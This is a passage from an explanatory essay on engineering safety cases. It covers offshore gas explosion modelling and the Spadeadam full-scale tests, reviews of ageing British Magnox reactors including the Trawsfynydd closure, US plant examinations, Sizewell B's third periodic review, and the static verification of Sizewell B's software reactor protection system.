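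The next step is to work out whether the gas forms a cloud that can explode. Some companies estimated the chance of this from the ratio of explosions to leaks in offshore accident records, without modelling how the gas behaved. Others assumed that the gas mixed perfectly with the air in the module. If 1 kilogram of methane a second, or about 1.5 cubic metres, leaks into a module with 50 cubic metres of fresh air blowing through each second, the average concentration settles at about 3 per cent. Methane starts to burn at 5 per cent, so on this calculation no explosion is possible. But real gas does not mix perfectly, and Brighton and colleagues warned that part of the cloud may burn even when the average concentration is too low.

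Most companies took the probability that a leak ignites at once from the same two sources. These values depend strongly on the leak rate, so a poor choice of hole sizes distorts the result a second time. Delayed ignition matters more for explosions because it gives a cloud time to build up. Some analysts estimated its probability by counting possible ignition sources in each module. Brighton and colleagues thought this involved guesswork but helped to show where a platform needed attention.

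More than twenty years later, Fløttum and colleagues still expected ignition to be the largest source of uncertainty, because so few leaks had ignited. Two of those that did, at the Gorm C platform in 2001 and Rough B in 2006, began when equipment burst. Both released gas much faster than the 96 kilograms a second that analysts commonly took as the maximum.

### Why small pipes raise the pressure

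Engineers measure the strength of an explosion as overpressure, the rise above normal atmospheric pressure. An overpressure of 1 bar pushes on each square metre of wall with a force equal to the weight of about ten tonnes.

A flame moving through still gas in the open burns fairly slowly and produces little pressure, but it speeds up among pipes and vessels. The hot burnt gas expands and pushes the unburnt gas ahead of it past the equipment, creating turbulence behind each obstacle. When the flame reaches this turbulent gas, its surface wrinkles and grows, so it burns more gas each second. The burnt gas then pushes harder on the gas ahead, which creates more turbulence. Hisken, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *45 Years of Modelling Gas Explosions with the PDR Concept*, identify this feedback as the main cause of high pressures in congested areas and note that obstacles as thin as 1 millimetre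 can significantly speed up the flame.

Many thin pipes are therefore worse than a few thick ones. Fløttum and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers replaced nine large pipes with 36 or 225 smaller ones, keeping the blocked volume the same. The pressure rose by a factor of 10 to 100. If the 225 pipes are as long as the original nine, each is a fifth as wide, and together they have five times the surface area. The gas also has to pass many more obstacles.

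Designers often used simple explosion models early on, before they had drawn the small pipes and cable trays. Many of these models came from experiments with only fairly large obstacles. Brighton and colleagues cite a paper on BP's Andrew platform, for which a simple model gave an overpressure of 0.5 bar, while a model that could represent small obstacles gave 3 bar, with a local peak of 6 bar. A wall would have to resist about 5 tonnes per square metre at 0.5 bar and about 30 at 3 bar.

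Even an advanced model could produce the same kind of underestimate if analysts entered only the major equipment. Some designers had tried to keep the pressure down by leaving large openings in the module walls and lining up vessels so that gas could flow out. According to Brighton and colleagues, pipework and cable trays in large modules could prevent these measures from working.

### A method for light panels, applied to bulkheads

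On mobile drilling rigs, gas from a blowout tends to collect where the crew handles drilling mud. Many rig owners estimated the explosion pressure there with a method that Cubbage and Simmonds had developed for enclosures with light vent panels. Such a panel gives way soon after ignition, when little gas has burnt, and the rest of the explosion can escape through the opening.

The method is valid for panels that open below 0.02 bar and weigh less than 24 kilograms per square metre, about as much as a steel sheet 3 millimetres thick. Some owners applied it to steel bulkheads, claiming that these would fail at 0.2 to 0.4 bar and relieve the pressure. A bulkhead of this strength holds the explosion in until the pressure reaches at least ten times the method's limit. It is also likely to be heavier than the panels. An 8-millimetre steel plate weighs about 63 kilograms per square metre, and after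 it breaks loose, the pressure can keep rising while the plate moves out of the way.

A 1989 British Gas review for the Department of Energy had already set out the models' validity limits, so an analyst could have found this mistake by reading them. The underestimates caused by small pipes were harder to avoid because nobody had yet tested the models in a full-size module.

### Damage and deaths

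Companies' safety cases differed widely on how much damage a given explosion pressure would do to a platform. Some companies said that damage to a module could start at 0.3 bar and be virtually complete at 0.6 bar, which agreed with studies of industrial plant hit by blast waves from military attack. Others said they had evidence that nothing significant would happen below 1 bar.

Brighton and colleagues thought such broad estimates did little to help a company find the weak points in a layout. On Piper Alpha, an explosion of only 30 to 80 kilograms of condensate broke the pipe in the next module. Better pipe mountings might prevent this sort of escalation at modest cost, but safety cases seldom discussed them. The cases also rarely covered the violent shaking of the whole platform as an explosion vents, which can disable emergency equipment far from the blast.

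The last step, estimating deaths from damage, had the weakest basis. HSE's *Explosion Consequence Assessment* explains that models of blast injury came mostly from the distant effects of conventional and nuclear weapons. Offshore, the victims are close to the explosion, and collapsing structures and falling debris cause many of the injuries. Analysts did not model these secondary effects and generally assumed that an explosion would kill everyone nearby, or some fraction of them. This assumption is cautious for people in the module but gives little indication of the risk to people beyond it. There were also few explosions to learn from. HSE counts ten in the North Sea above 0.2 bar between 1973 and 1997, five of which injured or killed someone.

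### Full-scale tests at Spadeadam

The experiments behind most explosion models were much smaller than a platform module. In *Extension of Onshore Basis of Safety Philosophy to Performance Standards for Protection*, Melville and Dickens (1995) assessed a major British producer's platforms using a simple model based on one-fifth-scale tests, extended to full size by computer. A review from the early 1990s, summarised by FABIG, an information group on fires and explosions, found no neutral evaluation of most of the models in use. Engineers could rank module layouts by how dangerous an explosion would be, but they could not accurately predict its pressure.

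Tolloczko and Selby report in *Blast and Fire Engineering Project for Topside Structures Phase 2* that some experts thought a 10 per cent margin of error was enough, though nobody knew where that figure came from. Calculated pressures had also risen when researchers moved to larger experiments and recalibrated their models.

Eleven organisations, including BP, Shell and HSE, paid for a programme of fire tests and full-scale explosion tests. British Gas built the explosion rig at its Spadeadam site in Cumbria. It was a steel frame up to 28 metres long, 12 metres wide and 8 metres high, with removable wall panels and with steel obstacles in place of vessels and pipework. For each test, the team filled it with gas and air and ignited the mixture with a single spark. The engineers designed the rig assuming that the pressure would not exceed 4 bar.

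Before the first explosion, the organisers asked modellers to predict the results and compared the predictions with one another. The modellers were then to receive some of the measurements, recalibrate their methods, and predict either a new arrangement or a test whose results they had not seen. The more a modeller had to change a method, the less anyone could trust it outside the conditions of its original data.

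FABIG's *Final Report on the Explosion Test Programme* describes 27 tests. The first six used only large obstacles, which filled about 7 per cent of the rig's volume and had an average diameter of 24 centimetres. The team then added smaller ones, which raised the filled volume to about 9 per cent and reduced the average diameter to 14 centimetres. According to Fløttum and colleagues, when the spark was in the middle, the highest pressure rose from 0.5 bar to between 2 and 3 bar after the smaller obstacles were added. When the spark was at one end, so that the flame could accelerate along the whole module, the pressure exceeded 4.4 bar. Many real platforms are more congested than the rig was.

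These results closely match the gap between the two calculations for Andrew and confirm that small obstacles were the main thing missing from the simple models. The pressures were also higher than the rig's designers had expected.

The blind predictions do not seem to have supported the models much. HSE concluded from this and later exercises that predictions of explosion loads on equipment and structures were "highly uncertain". A separate comparison covered FLACS, the most widely used offshore explosion program. According to Fløttum and colleagues, its predictions were on average 30 per cent too low for tests without water sprays, and the errors were greatest at the highest pressures. This was an easier test than a blind prediction because the measurements already existed.

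The tests ran from May 1995 to March 1997, but companies needed accepted safety cases by November 1995. HSE therefore had to judge the first cases before most of the full-scale evidence was available.

The tests also changed what companies could reasonably promise. At 4 bar, a wall eight metres square has to resist a force equal to the weight of about 2,600 tonnes. FABIG's *Blast and Fire Engineering for Topside Structures Phase 3b* concludes that designing a platform for the worst possible explosion is generally not practical. A company has to consider the whole range of explosions and reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This made the uncertain explosion frequencies more important, because a company that cannot design for the worst explosion has to argue that it is rare.

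### What could be done on existing platforms

HSE responded to the Spadeadam results by paying for another 45 full-scale tests between May 1997 and March 1998, partly to find ways of reducing explosion pressures on existing installations. FABIG's *Blast and Fire Engineering for Topside Structures Phase 3a* says the team tried fewer walls, several arrangements of water sprays, denser equipment and scaffolding. The team also repeated some tests to see whether the results agreed.

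The models' predictions often did not match the test results. Fløttum and colleagues report peak pressures from 7.6 to 35 bar in nearly identical tests, so no single prediction could have matched them all. Some of the most violent explosions happened with all four sides of the rig open, although removing walls normally lets pressure escape. A later study attributed the high pressures to a handful of tests in which the flame became fast enough to merge with the pressure wave ahead of it and turn into a detonation. The industry had long considered this impossible for natural gas in an accident. Opening up a module still helps in many cases, but in a large, congested one it may not prevent the worst explosions.

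Water sprays that were already running before the explosion cut the pressure from about 5 bar to between 0.5 and 0.8 bar in one arrangement, and from more than 10 bar to 0.3 bar in the later series. The sprays stir the gas and at first speed up the flame. As the flame accelerates, however, the rush of air ahead of it breaks the drops into a fine mist, which absorbs heat and slows or stops the flame. In smaller experiments the flame had less distance in which to break up the drops, and the sprays sometimes raised the pressure, so those tests underestimated the value of water as well as the danger of an explosion.

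A deluge system helps only if its nozzles are clear and it starts before the gas ignites. Many of the nozzles on Piper Alpha were blocked. According to Fløttum and colleagues, a deluge system usually starts 20 to 30 seconds after gas is detected.

The first two series had used still gas in an even mixture, usually filling the whole rig. In 1995, many safety cases still called this the worst case, although experiments had already shown that turbulence from a high-pressure leak can make an explosion stronger. A third series, between 1999 and 2002, used realistic leaks. Fløttum and colleagues describe one test in which the cloud was equivalent to filling 48 per cent of the module with the most explosive mixture. It produced 25 per cent more pressure than a still cloud that filled the module. Most leaks fill much less of a module, so a still cloud that fills it remains a severe test, but it is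 not an upper limit.

### Explosion modelling in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now rely on computer simulations of fluid flow far more than they did in 1995. Fløttum and colleagues estimate that a typical study for a new platform needs about 1,000 simulations of gas spreading and 300 to 400 of explosions, which a reasonably powerful system can run in a week. The whole study often takes two or three months.

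Small pipes are still the main difficulty. A simulation divides the module into cells, and no computer can handle cells small enough to follow the flame around every pipe on a platform. The standard programs therefore record how much of each cell is open, then add drag and turbulence to represent the objects inside it. Hisken and colleagues say that FLACS has taken this approach since its first release in 1986 and that the general description still fits the January 2025 version. The results can depend heavily on the cell size. Researchers also have few good measurements of turbulence in explosions, because each test gives only one brief signal at each sensor and they would need hundreds of repeats to separate out the random part of that signal.

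Hisken and colleagues compared two current programs on hydrogen explosions in a shipping container. When the experimenters added a rack of gas bottles, a development version of FLACS predicted pressures that were too high, which is an error on the safe side. The other program's predictions (PDRFoam) barely changed.

Detailed modern design files may represent a single pipe as dozens of flat plates. Fløttum and colleagues found that FLACS could treat these plates as extra obstacles and predict too much pressure. Designers still have to decide how strong to make walls and decks before they know where most of the pipework will go. Analysts can add a general allowance for the missing equipment, but by 2019 they preferred to model what they expected the finished module to contain, based on earlier designs. Fløttum and colleagues considered the uncertainty significant with either method.

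The full-scale tests are still the standard for checking explosion models. DNV checks EXSIM, the rival program it sells, against the two later Spadeadam series. An industry project is also running new tests, and Crewe (2024), in *CostFX*, describes it as a source of data on both hydrocarbon and hydrogen explosions. In 2026, FABIG announced results from its large hydrogen experiments and a lecture on why recent findings mean engineers should rethink how they design pipes and their supports to withstand blasts.

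Hisken and colleagues point out that because so many offshore companies use FLACS, a change in its results changes the apparent risk across the industry. A platform could cross a risk limit after a software update that improves the model, without any change to the platform's equipment.

### What the risk figures were good for

All these uncertainties affect the quantitative risk assessment (QRA). If five steps are each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the final figure is wrong by a factor of 32. Brighton and colleagues concluded that when two safety cases gave different risks from oil and gas leaks, the difference might come from the methods, data and assumptions rather than the platforms. Some operators reworked their analyses after discussions with HSE, and their predicted risks changed significantly.

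Norway published a common procedure for explosion risk analysis, but Fløttum and colleagues found that different consultancies' results still did not seem to converge. They also suspected that the figures had become partly circular. Analysts know that 0.7 bar is a common design pressure and may consider it reasonable because earlier analyses arrived at it, but those analyses may have reflected what builders could achieve.

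QRA is easiest to defend as a way to compare options on one platform. Fløttum and colleagues, who criticise the method at length, still call it a very good tool for comparing design changes. Many errors cancel out in such a comparison. If the true leak frequency is twice the estimate, a faster shutdown valve and a stronger wall both prevent twice as many deaths, so their ranking doesn't change.

Melville and Dickens used a risk model to set a minimum reliability for each protective system. They varied the assumed reliability of each system until the chance of losing the platform's emergency facilities was acceptably low. They often could not find a sound reason for the equipment already installed. In some areas, two systems guarded against the same hazard and neither had received suitable maintenance. The analysis showed the operator which equipment to maintain first, even though most of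 the failure rates were published averages. The company planned to replace these with its own test results.

Brighton and colleagues wanted more analyses of this kind, but found that most offshore QRAs did not make them easy. Rankings can also be wrong when an error affects one option more than another. A model that omits cable trays cannot show the benefit of moving them, and one that omits small leaks understates the value of detectors that find them.

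A ranking is also not enough for the ALARP test, which depends on how large the risk is. Suppose the top-ranked option is a £2 million blast wall that would prevent 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years. At £10 million per death prevented, the company might reasonably refuse to build it. If the true figure is 0.1 deaths a year, the wall may still rank first, but it costs £1 million per death prevented and refusal is much harder to defend.

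A company could keep a simple explosion model if it showed that higher pressures would not greatly increase the risk. HSE did not expect companies to remove all the uncertainty, and Brighton and colleagues wrote that safety cases are "not academic exercises in theoretical physics". For a platform like Andrew, the analysts would have to repeat the calculation with a pressure of 3 bar instead of 0.5 bar. If the second calculation gave many more deaths, the company needed a better model or a safer layout.

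## Rebuilding the safety argument for old nuclear reactors

Unlike the offshore companies, Britain's nuclear operators already had decades of safety papers. But by the 1980s their oldest reactors were nearing the end of their expected lives, and much of the plant was behind thick concrete, where nobody could examine it.

Britain's first commercial reactors are called Magnox after the magnesium alloy around their uranium fuel. Pressurised carbon dioxide carries heat from a core of graphite bricks to boilers, which make steam for the turbines. Eleven stations with 26 reactors started up between 1956 and 1971, beginning with Calder Hall in Cumbria. Several consortia designed them, so they differ considerably in detail. Nine stations have steel pressure vessels around the core, and the last two, Oldbury and Wylfa, have concrete ones.

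None of these reactors has the outer containment building that surrounds a pressurised water reactor. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's National Report* (1998), they did not need one, because a loss of gas would not cause large-scale fuel failure in any accident the designers had allowed for. Without one, safety depended heavily on the reactor vessel not bursting.

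### Licences for a 25-year life

Calder Hall opened before Parliament created nuclear licensing in 1959. *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process*, by Jones, Moscrop and colleagues, explains that operators originally met their licence conditions with deterministic analysis. Engineers chose the faults a reactor had to withstand, known as its design basis, and calculated whether the fuel would stay within its limits during each one. The method does not cover faults that nobody listed or components that have changed since the calculation.

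In the late 1960s, engineers discovered that some steel nuts, bolts and washers inside the reactors were oxidising rapidly. The oxide took up more room than the metal, which strained the bolts and broke some of them. A calculation that assumed the bolts were sound could not have revealed this problem. Operators brought it under control by lowering the temperature of the gas leaving the core to below 370°C and starting annual inspections.

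When the owners appraised the investment, they assumed that each station would run for at least 20 to 25 years. In the late 1970s, they told the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, by then part of HSE, that they wanted to run the stations for longer. The inspectorate made its agreement conditional on a Long Term Safety Review, a new review of the whole plant. According to the inspectorate's *Report by HM NII on the results of Magnox LTSRs and PSRs* (2000), each operator had to confirm that the plant was safe enough to continue, identify anything that might limit its life, compare the plant with modern standards, and make any improvement that was reasonably practicable.

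### Recovering the original case

Each operator began by combining its original safety papers with an account of what it had changed since. HSE received more than 40 detailed reports for each station, on subjects from aircraft crashes to fuel-lifting equipment. The inspectorate did not prescribe a format. Its inspectors met the writers and visited the sites to check that they understood the main safety issues.

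The inspectorate's summary lists no lost drawings or calculations among its findings, but information was often scattered. At Wylfa, inspectors asked for a single document combining the engineering case for the dry fuel stores with the arrangements for running and maintaining them. They wanted similar documents for the radioactive waste facilities at every station.

Some questions concerned the original construction. About thirty years after Oldbury opened, its operator had to report on the build quality of the structure that supports the core. The inspectorate found significant problems with the report and was still discussing them with the operator in 2000.

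A standard licence condition required operators to keep the relevant documents for 30 years unless HSE approved another period, but Calder Hall had permission to run for up to 50 years. Operators could also lose knowledge when staff left. After several reorganisations of the industry, the inspectorate wanted future reviews to check that operators still had people who could understand their own safety cases.

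### Comparing old plant with modern standards

Comparing a 1960s reactor with the standards of the 1990s was meant to show where the old design needed reinforcing. HSE did not expect full compliance, but for each shortfall the operator had to improve the plant or justify leaving it unchanged.

Modern standards limited the reliability that an operator could claim for any single safety system, such as a reactor's shutdown system, because one underlying fault can disable all of its parts at once. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands and the operator needs one in a million, it has to add a second shutdown system that works differently, however well the existing one has performed.

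The first two reviews, of Berkeley and Bradwell, raised 12 issues that inspectors expected to find at most of the other stations. In 1988, the operators agreed to give these issues priority everywhere instead of waiting for each station's review. By 1994, they had dealt with most of them, at a cost of roughly £100 million. The table draws on the accounts by HSE and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate.

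| Subject | What was missing | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Some stations had no shutdown system separate from the control rods | Installed additional, separate trip circuits and, at most of these stations, jointed control rods |
| Cooling after shutdown | At some stations, a major fire or steam release could disable both supplies of boiler water | Added a third supply with its own water sources, diesel pumps and pipes |
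| Control room | No station had another place where staff could follow an emergency if they lost the control room | Built emergency indication centres with duplicate instruments |
| Earthquakes | Operators had not shown how strong an earthquake each plant could survive | Analysed the plant and strengthened parts of it |
| Steel pressure vessels | Nobody had inspected significant areas of the vessels and gas ducts since the reactors started | Extended ultrasonic inspection to more of the welds and tested more samples of steel |

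The jointed rods still did not meet all the modern requirements for a separate and different system, but HSE accepted them as a realistic and cost-effective improvement.

The work on earthquakes took the longest. Operators first assessed whether the plant would remain safe if the ground accelerated at a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity. The inspectorate then wanted a margin beyond that, so the main operator adopted as its standard an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years, which has about a 0.4 per cent chance of happening during a 40-year life. Methods of analysis had also improved, and the operators had to use the new ones to reassess the safety equipment. In 2000, Oldbury still had masonry walls to strengthen, and Sizewell A still had to secure some of its essential batteries. The earthquake work at Wylfa was expected to continue into 2003, 32 years after the plant opened.

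The inspectorate imposed 235 key requirements for further work on the eight stations whose totals appear in its summary, from 17 at Bradwell to 49 at Hinkley Point A. These totals are a poor measure of danger, since many requirements called only for more analysis. The inspectorate had not made any of the stations still operating in 2000 stop while they completed the work, although it at first gave Hinkley Point A only limited clearance for its pressure vessels. As with the offshore cases, it was relying partly on promises of later work. It later called the programme on the 12 issues "a major success story", but it was judging its own programme. The extra pumps and shutdown equipment are better evidence that the reactors became safer.

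### Steel that nobody could fully inspect

A steel vessel can fail suddenly if it contains a crack longer than a critical length. By the standard formula, this length is proportional to (toughness ÷ stress)², where toughness is the steel's resistance to cracks spreading. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel more brittle. If they halve its toughness, the critical length falls to a quarter. Stresses in Magnox vessels were generally low, so only a fairly large crack would have been dangerous, but operators still had to show that none was present.

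Part of their evidence came from a test done before the reactor first ran, in which engineers raised the pressure in the vessel above its working level. Since the vessel survived, it was very unlikely to contain a crack above a certain size at that time. The inspectorate told operators to confirm that a smaller crack, which the vessel could have had and still passed the test, would not grow and cause a failure during the station's life. To do that, they needed to know how tough the steel still was after decades of radiation, which they could not learn from the original test. Some operators also changed their operating rules to keep the stressed parts of the vessel warmer, because warm steel is less brittle.

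Inspection could cover only part of the vessels. HSE accepted good results from the accessible welds as extra evidence about the rest, because the manufacturers had used similar materials, shapes and standards throughout. Results from Sizewell A suggest some caution about this reasoning. After a shutdown in late 1995, the operator inspected the boiler shells and found reactor 1's fit for continued service, but three of reactor 2's boilers had significant weld defects. Reactor 2 did not get permission to restart until March 1999, after extensive repairs. Boilers are not reactor vessels, but the condition of these two sets differed even though they belonged to the same station.

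### Trawsfynydd

The two reactors at Trawsfynydd in north Wales began operating in 1965. The design of their cores exposed their pressure vessels to more than twice the neutron dose of any other steel Magnox vessel.

Nuclear Electric, the operator, shut down both reactors in February 1991. That April, the minister Heathcoat-Amory told Parliament that the company was adjusting them to run at a lower gas pressure because of new data on the irradiated steel (Hansard, 1991). Lower pressure reduces the stress on the vessel. If stress falls in proportion, a 10 per cent reduction in pressure makes the critical crack about 23 per cent longer. By January 1992 he was describing a wider review of the vessel welds, and the company was still discussing its case for a restart with the inspectorate (Hansard, 1992). The reactors were still shut in April 1993, and on 20 July Nuclear Electric announced that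 it would close the station.

HSE later described the company's safety case for the vessels. It had several strands:

- cautious design, construction and operating conditions;
- the original pressure test and later inspections;
- the vessel's tolerance of defects, and equipment for detecting leaks;
- an understanding of how radiation affects steel, with operating temperatures chosen to keep it from becoming brittle.

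Bishop and Bloomfield recommend supporting an important claim with independent arguments, but several of these strands depended on the same fact, the present toughness of the steel. Engineers need this figure to calculate what size of defect the vessel can tolerate, whether a crack would leak before the vessel burst, and how warm the steel must be. The company had estimated the toughness by extrapolating from relatively few test results. The inspectorate rejected the case because it thought the cautious assumptions elsewhere did not make up for this weakness.

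The official accounts differ slightly on what made the station uneconomic. HSE reported that Nuclear Electric considered it too expensive to produce more data on irradiated steel. The inspectorate, summarising the company's announcement, referred to the "economic penalties" of maintaining adequate safety margins on the vessels. Those penalties could also include output lost by running at lower pressure. The inspectorate had not finished reviewing the rest of the station, but concluded that none of the other outstanding issues would have prevented a restart.

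Doubts about the vessels kept the reactors shut, and the cost of resolving them led Nuclear Electric to close the station. The inspectorate refused to accept the evidence it had, but it did not order the closure or find that the vessels were about to fail. HSE's account gives no estimate of the cost, so outsiders cannot check whether the company's judgement was reasonable. The station might have closed soon anyway. Berkeley and Hunterston A, which were about the same age, had already closed for economic reasons before completing the work the inspectorate wanted.

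After Trawsfynydd closed, engineers began taking steel samples from its reactor vessels to check models that supported other stations' safety cases. Obtaining this data had been too expensive for Trawsfynydd, although it was the station that needed it most.

Hinkley Point A closed in similar circumstances in 2000. It had passed a further safety review in 1995, but both reactors shut in December 1999 after new uncertainties about the steel undermined the case for operating them. The operator submitted a revised case in March 2000, and the inspectorate asked for more assurance, which the operator expected to be expensive. In May, the operator announced that the station would not reopen, citing business reasons.

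### The American examinations

In November 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also asked every operator to re-examine its existing plants, but the question was narrower. It requested an Individual Plant Examination, which the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination* defines as a "risk analysis" that identifies a particular plant's vulnerabilities to severe accidents.

Each examination estimated how often accidents would damage the reactor core and how well the containment building would then perform. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s final report, *Individual plant examination program*, covers 75 submissions for 108 reactors. The submissions dealt with accidents that began inside the plant, including internal floods. Operators examined earthquakes, fires and other hazards in a separate programme. The NRC checked whether the operators' methods could find vulnerabilities but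 did not try to verify the results.

*Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, found that only 20 per cent of plants explicitly reported any vulnerabilities. The figure is hard to interpret because the NRC had not defined "vulnerability" and operators used their own definitions. If one operator counted any accident sequence more frequent than once in 10,000 years and another used once in 1,000, a sequence expected once in 5,000 years would be a vulnerability at the first plant but not at the second. Most operators also proposed improvements that they had not classed as responses to vulnerabilities, so the 20 per cent figure understates how many plants found something worth changing.

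The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, criticised the NRC for requiring accident calculations without setting minimum standards for them. It found that reported probabilities varied widely between almost identical plants. It also objected that the calculations covered only core damage and ignored spent fuel pools, which can hold large amounts of radioactive material. HSE found a similar problem with the offshore risk figures.

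An Individual Plant Examination was a risk analysis. Unlike a British safety case, it did not have to combine ageing, inspections, waste storage and the comparison with modern standards into one argument that the whole plant was safe enough to keep running. But the American programme required a fuller analysis of accident probabilities than the limited one required by the first British reviews.

### Sizewell B's third review

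In 1990, a new standard licence condition required British operators to carry out periodic safety reviews, normally every ten years. The operator must reassess the safety case, compare it and the plant with current standards, and show that the plant will remain safe until the next review. Because steel vessels and graphite cores age too unpredictably for a ten-year interval, Magnox operators had to reassess them more often, and inspectors looked at the results before allowing a reactor to restart after its regular maintenance shutdown.

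Britain still had nine operating reactors in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026). Eight are advanced gas-cooled reactors, the successors to Magnox, and the ninth is the pressurised water reactor at Sizewell B. In March 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which had replaced the old inspectorate, placed the gas-cooled station at Hartlepool under enhanced attention. The areas it wanted to improve included the production of safety cases.

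Sizewell B began generating in 1995. Its operator, EDF, plans to stop generating there in 2035 but hopes to continue for at least 20 more years. EDF began the station's third review in 2021 and submitted it in January 2024. EDF's staff walked round the plant looking for hazards and signs of deterioration, studied operating experience, and compared the plant and its safety case with changes in codes and standards. They found 42 safety-significant issues to resolve later and 295 issues of low significance, but no problem that EDF had to fix before ONR's decision. EDF concluded that the station was safe to run until 2035.

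The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) reports on 15 assessments of this work. ONR considered the review adequate in 12 of them, including all the engineering subjects. The other three covered the analysis of faults, hazards inside the plant such as fire, and hazards from outside such as earthquakes. EDF could not provide evidence that it had reviewed these parts of the safety case in enough depth, and it had left out some of the fault analysis. EDF's internal reviewers had examined the submission, and its nuclear safety committee had supported the work.

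ONR sent EDF an enforcement letter, made 16 findings that called for further work, and required EDF to resubmit the inadequate parts. Until EDF did so, ONR could not judge the claim that the station would be safe until 2035. It allowed the reactor to keep running because neither its inspectors nor EDF had found an immediate safety problem. It is reasonable to distinguish a poor review of a safety case from an unsafe plant. But if nobody has properly examined part of the fault analysis, the lack of known problems there is weak evidence that none exist.

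Some safety-significant recommendations from the previous review were also unfinished. ONR's guidance normally allows two years to complete them after the review's decision date, which was January 2015. EDF argued that the remaining risk needed no immediate action. ONR recommended an inspection by January 2028 to check that the company was resolving such problems on time. ONR had already raised some of the latest shortcomings in reviews of EDF's gas-cooled reactors, and the company began investigating why it had not learned from them.

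## Justifying computer-based reactor protection

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with software in its primary protection system, according to Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*. Its operator had to show that the software would work in an emergency, but engineers then had no accepted way to calculate how reliable a program was.

A reactor protection system is separate from the controls that staff use day to day. It takes measurements such as the neutron level in the core, the pressure and flow of the coolant, and the water level in the steam generators. If a measurement crosses a set limit, the system trips the reactor by dropping the control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction. It also starts extra cooling, because the fuel keeps producing heat. In *Verlässliche Systemsoftware*, a lecture from the Technical University of Dortmund,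 Ulbrich (2024) puts this heat at about 174 megawatts for Sizewell B, or 5 per cent of the reactor's full thermal power.

### Why Sizewell B has two protection systems

The primary system has four channels, each with its own sensors, computers, power supply and cable routes. The channels communicate through optical links, so an electrical fault in one cannot damage another. Any two channels can trip the reactor, so if one is out of use for maintenance and another breaks down, the remaining two can still shut it down.

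This arrangement protects well against broken parts but poorly against programming mistakes. If four channels run the same program and receive nearly the same measurements, a mistake that causes one to fail will probably cause them all to fail. Ulbrich gives a target of one failure in 1,000 demands for a single channel and one in 10,000 for all four together. If the channels failed independently, three of them would fail together about four times in a billion demands. The much weaker target allows for causes that could disable several channels at once.

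The secondary system uses analogue circuits and has no software. In 1989 the minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

Engineers measure a protection system's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when required. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the regulator ONR's guidance for its inspectors, gives figures of 1 in 1,000 for Sizewell B's primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. If the two systems fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of these figures, 1 in 10 million. But if the secondary failed for the same reason as the primary in 1 per cent of the primary's failures, the pair would fail about once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times more often. A secondary system without software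 cannot contain the same programming mistake as the primary, so independence is easier to defend.

Sizewell B's secondary system does not cover the rarest faults. For a fault that happens once a year, the plant needs both systems to keep the expected frequency of an unprotected accident down to once in 10 million years. For a fault expected once in 10,000 years, the primary system achieves that frequency alone, provided it works 999 times in 1,000.

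### Good workmanship and ordinary tests

The inspectorate would not let Nuclear Electric load fuel until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system, according to Hansard (1990). At the time, the company planned to load fuel in December 1993. The minister Heathcoat-Amory said the inspectorate wanted a demonstration of "excellence of production", an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards (Hansard). Another minister explained in Hansard (1992) that compliance with international standards was only one part of the assessment.

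*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, explains why the inspectorate asked for so much. If a stepladder holds 150 kilograms, it will also hold 90, so one test covers every smaller load. Software tests can't be extended this way, because a program that responds correctly to pressures of 164 and 166 bar may still contain a mistake that appears only at 165. The study group advised engineers to assume that even fairly small programs contain design faults.

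A careful development process makes such faults less likely, but nobody could calculate a probability of failure from a record of good practice. The study group also thought that no testing method was well enough proven to establish that probability. The inspectorate therefore used its Special Case Procedure, which was for equipment whose technology rules out the usual demonstration. The operator had to base its argument on several kinds of evidence, so that each could make up for weaknesses in the others. The study group described the requirements as a "heavy burden".

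Much of this evidence was produced after Westinghouse, the American supplier, had written the software. Contractors and Nuclear Electric's own staff reviewed the design documents, then analysed the code, compared it with the contents of the chips and ran simulated emergencies. Ulbrich estimates that these activities took 250 person-years in total, without giving a figure for each, and adds that Westinghouse had already put in about as much effort.

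### Proving the code against its specification

Static analysis examines a program without running it. TA Consultancy Services analysed the primary system's software, about 100,000 lines, with MALPAS, a set of static analysis tools from a Ministry of Defence research centre at Malvern. Ward (1993) describes the project in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*.

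The simpler MALPAS tools find faults such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. A more powerful tool derives a formula for each output in terms of the inputs. Suppose the specification requires a trip at 165 bar or more, but a programmer has written "more than 165". A tester would notice only by trying exactly 165. The formula covers every possible pressure, so an analyst who compares it with the specification can see the mistake. For the strictest check, the analyst states what must be true before and after each piece of code runs, and MALPAS tries to prove that the code satisfies those conditions.

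The analysts worked through the program one procedure at a time, starting with those that called no others. MALPAS could not handle pointers (variables that hold the memory address of other data), so the team replaced them, mostly automatically. Some formulas were too complicated for MALPAS to simplify until the analysts rewrote them. Ulbrich says their instructions were about 200 pages long.

The team sent Nuclear Electric about 2,000 comments:

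| Result | Share of comments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible malfunction of the protection system | None | 0 |
| Change to the requirements or specification | 40% | 800 |
| Non-critical change to the code | 8% | 160 |
| No change | 52% | 1,040 |

The analysts found no possible malfunction, which is good evidence that the program did what its specification required. The 800 comments on the documents are less reassuring. Correcting the documents helps engineers who later modify the program, but the analysts were also using those documents to judge the code. If the program had faithfully reproduced a mistake in the specification, the proof would still have succeeded. Littlewood and colleagues considered mistakes in the requirements the most serious kind.

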